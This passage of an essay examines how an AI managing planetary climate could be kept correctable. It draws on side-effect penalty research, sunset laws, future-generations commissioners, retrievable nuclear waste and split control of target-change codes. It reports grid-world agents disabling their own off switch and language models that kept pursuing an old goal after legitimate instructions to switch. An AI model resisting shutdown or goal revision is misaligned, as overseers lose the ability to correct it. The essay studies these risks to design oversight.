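| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry person can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | In most versions, rescues a vase for a reward, then puts it back on the belt to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these faults |

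An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time, so the penalty caused the interference. A planetary manager with the same baseline might try to stop people from making any permanent change. With the inaction baseline, a manager that was rewarded for saving a dying reef might later have a reason to let it die.

Another test gave the agent a chance to disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, versions that penalised only lost possibilities disabled the switch, so a penalty for irreversibility doesn't guarantee that people can still turn the agent off. With the same baseline, versions that penalised any change left the switch alone, but such a penalty also discourages improvements.

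Krakovna and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem. Their method compares every pair of states, which is impossible in anything much larger than a grid world, and it needs a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. They also point out that doing nothing is sometimes a disaster. Letting go of the wheel on a winding road leads to a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so an agent that compares its actions with that outcome has no reason to avoid spilling the coffee itself. Doing nothing would be just as poor a baseline for a manager in the middle of a cooling programme.

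Later researchers replaced the full list of states with measures of reversibility that an agent can learn. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes a learned measure that rises when a change is hard to reverse, which designers can subtract from the reward. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a 2021 method that learns reversibility from the order in which observations occur. If an intact vase always comes before a broken one and never after, breaking is probably irreversible. This method would be unreliable for a planet because instruments have recorded only one period of rapid warming, with no cooling afterward. A system that learned from those records might conclude that nobody could ever reverse the warming.

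Most recent work concerns language-model agents that use software tools. Some systems block actions that are hard to undo, and *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes classifying agents' actions by reversibility. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) automatically raises a penalty after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a safe one. This works when an agent makes many small mistakes and can learn from each, but an AI managing planetary systems could cause the loss of an ice sheet before the penalty rose enough to prevent it.

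### Laws that expire

Lawmakers can use a blunter method and give a law an end date. On 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not ruin it. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that time. He thought the power to repeal a bad law was not enough, because factions and self-interested officials could block the repeal.

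Madison replied to Jefferson in 1790 that some debts pay for improvements that later generations enjoy, and that regular expiry would leave gaps in government. Modern sunset clauses apply Jefferson's idea of expiry to single laws, with mixed results. The US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020, after several renewals.

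A sunset clause would bind an AI manager only if expiry took away something it needed, such as access to aircraft or money. But suddenly stopping a cooling programme would be dangerous. Renewing the mandate every 19 years for a thousand years would take about 52 votes. If each vote had a 2% chance of failing through deadlock or neglect, the chance of at least one accidental lapse would be about 65%. The law should therefore make a slow phase-out the default when a mandate is not renewed.

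*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates that half of the national constitutions written since 1789 end within about 19 years, which happens to be the term Jefferson proposed. Only about one in five reaches 50. At that rate, a constitution would have roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of outlasting a cooling programme of 220 years. A new constitution can keep old treaties in force, so the programme's legal basis might be more likely to survive than the constitution itself.

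The same study found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are fairly easy to amend, are more detailed, and were drafted by more groups. This correlation may not be causal, since stable countries may be more likely to write such constitutions. But it suggests that an AI manager's mandate could last longer if there is a way to revise it.

### Representatives for people not yet born

Some countries have appointed officials to represent future generations. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner who could ask for time to study a bill before a vote. When his term ended in 2006, parliament did not replace him and later abolished the post. Hungary appointed an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then reduced the role to a deputy's position under its new constitution in 2012.

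Wales has kept its commissioner for future generations, an office created by a 2015 law. Public bodies have to publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations and explain why they reject any. In 2019 the first minister cancelled a planned motorway that the commissioner had opposed, although he also cited its cost.

None of these officials could overrule a government, and two of the three offices lost their independence within about a decade. An official with the same powers could not overrule an AI manager either. The power to delay would be more useful, particularly before an irreversible decision. Even with that power, the official would have to guess what people in 2500 will want, and might depend on the manager's own forecasts.

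A separate source of evidence could reduce that dependence. In *The Politics of Deep Time*, Hanusch argues that political systems run on election cycles of a few years, or on programmes of a few decades at best. He calls for an internationally coordinated "deep-time observatory" that would compile an inventory of how societies interact with processes on geological timescales, and would inform decisions without controlling them. An independent body that kept and published its own measurements would make it harder for an AI manager to mislead its supervisors.

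### Nuclear waste that people can take back

Nuclear waste repositories are among the few engineering projects with planning periods as long as those of an AI manager. US rules for some of the most dangerous waste require a repository to limit leaks for 10,000 years, but its designers can count on guards and maintenance for no more than the first 100 years. After that, rock and sealed tunnels must limit the leaks on their own.

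Retrievability means designing a radioactive waste repository so that people can remove the waste if they change their minds. French law requires the planned Cigéo repository to stay reversible for at least a century, so that later generations can continue the project, alter it or take waste out. In Germany, operators put about 126,000 drums of waste into the Asse salt mine between 1967 and 1978 without planning for retrieval. Water later leaked in, and a 2013 law requires the operators to recover the drums, but recovery is not due to start until the 2030s.

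Tunnels left open to keep waste retrievable need upkeep and can let in thieves or floodwater. French planners accept these drawbacks for a limited period, after which they can seal the site. An AI manager's designers could similarly test an intervention at a reversible scale for decades before allowing a permanent version.

Physical barriers would bind an AI manager more reliably than a law or a commissioner, since it can't reinterpret a concrete seal. They suit carbon removal better than cooling, because carbon dioxide that has turned into rock stays there even if every institution collapses, while a cooling programme fails as soon as people stop maintaining it. This is a strong reason to prefer carbon removal over permanent cooling, even if removal costs more.

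### The long reflection

A more ambitious proposal is to postpone the largest decisions. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, and then take as long as it needs to work out what future is best. He and William MacAskill call this second stage the long reflection, and it might last for centuries. An AI manager could support it by keeping the planet within its safe operating space while people debated, without trying to decide the answer for them.

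Robin Hanson called the long reflection a very bad idea in a 2021 blog post. He argued that even within a few decades, many people's ordinary choices add up to changes that nobody can practically reverse. Preventing all such changes would take something close to a world government, with far more power than it would need just to prevent wars or pandemics. People might also get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could prolong it forever.

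This objection is even stronger for a planet, because the sea will keep rising during the debate whatever the manager does. MacAskill partly answers it in *What We Owe the Future*. He thinks a true long reflection is unlikely and treats it as an ideal to approximate by keeping options open and letting different societies try different ways of living. On that reading, a manager would block a short list of irreversible harms and leave everything else alone, which requires much less power than stopping all change.

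### Who may change the objective

All of these methods eventually require someone with the authority to revise the AI manager's goals. The manager is a poor choice because it would judge each change by the goals it already has. A single government with this authority could set the planet's temperature for everyone else. If 20 governments all had to agree, and each was independently 90% likely to support a justified change, the change would pass only about 12% of the time.

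One approach is to make decisions harder to change when their effects are harder to undo. The table gives an invented example for a cooling programme.

| Decision | Who decides | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly dose | The AI manager | It publishes each dose and the reasons for it |
| Temperature target | Delegates from all governments | Majority votes in two successive decades |
| Ban on making a region uninhabitable | The same delegates | Three-quarters majorities in two successive decades |
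| The voting rules themselves | The same delegates | Three-quarters majorities, with new rules in force ten years later |

Sweden uses a version of the double vote for constitutional amendments. Parliament must pass the same text twice, with a general election in between. If a narrow interest group controlled a majority in 20% of decades, and control in one decade were independent of control in the next, it would win two votes a decade apart only 4% of the time. But a justified change would also take ten years, so the delegates would need a quicker way to make small temporary adjustments.

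Capture can happen through the revision procedure itself. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The constitution required a two-thirds majority for such a change, but this gave little protection once the Nazis controlled who could vote. They had arrested or excluded the Communist members and surrounded the vote with armed men, and the Act passed with the required majority.

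A procedure can also stop working if nobody uses it. The United States last adopted a newly proposed constitutional amendment in 1971. If nobody had changed an AI manager's target for 50 years, officials might no longer know how, and the manager's software might no longer respond properly. In the experiments on inherited goals, some recent language models kept pursuing an old goal after receiving legitimate instructions to switch, which gives some reason for concern.

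No written rule is fully secure, because someone has to enforce it. Dividing the practical means of control would be more robust. For example, three groups of countries could each hold part of the aircraft fleet and the codes that authorise a new target, with any two able to act. Suppose each group has a 1% chance of being captured in a given year, and the others can restore it by the next. Over a 220-year programme, the chance that two are captured in the same year is about 6%, compared with an 89% chance of capture for a single controller with the same annual risk. The real figure would be higher than 6% if one war, or one persuasive AI, could reach all three groups at once.

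Every few years, these groups could also rehearse by voting to change the target by a hundredth of a degree, checking that the manager obeyed, and then running the programme for a month without the manager.
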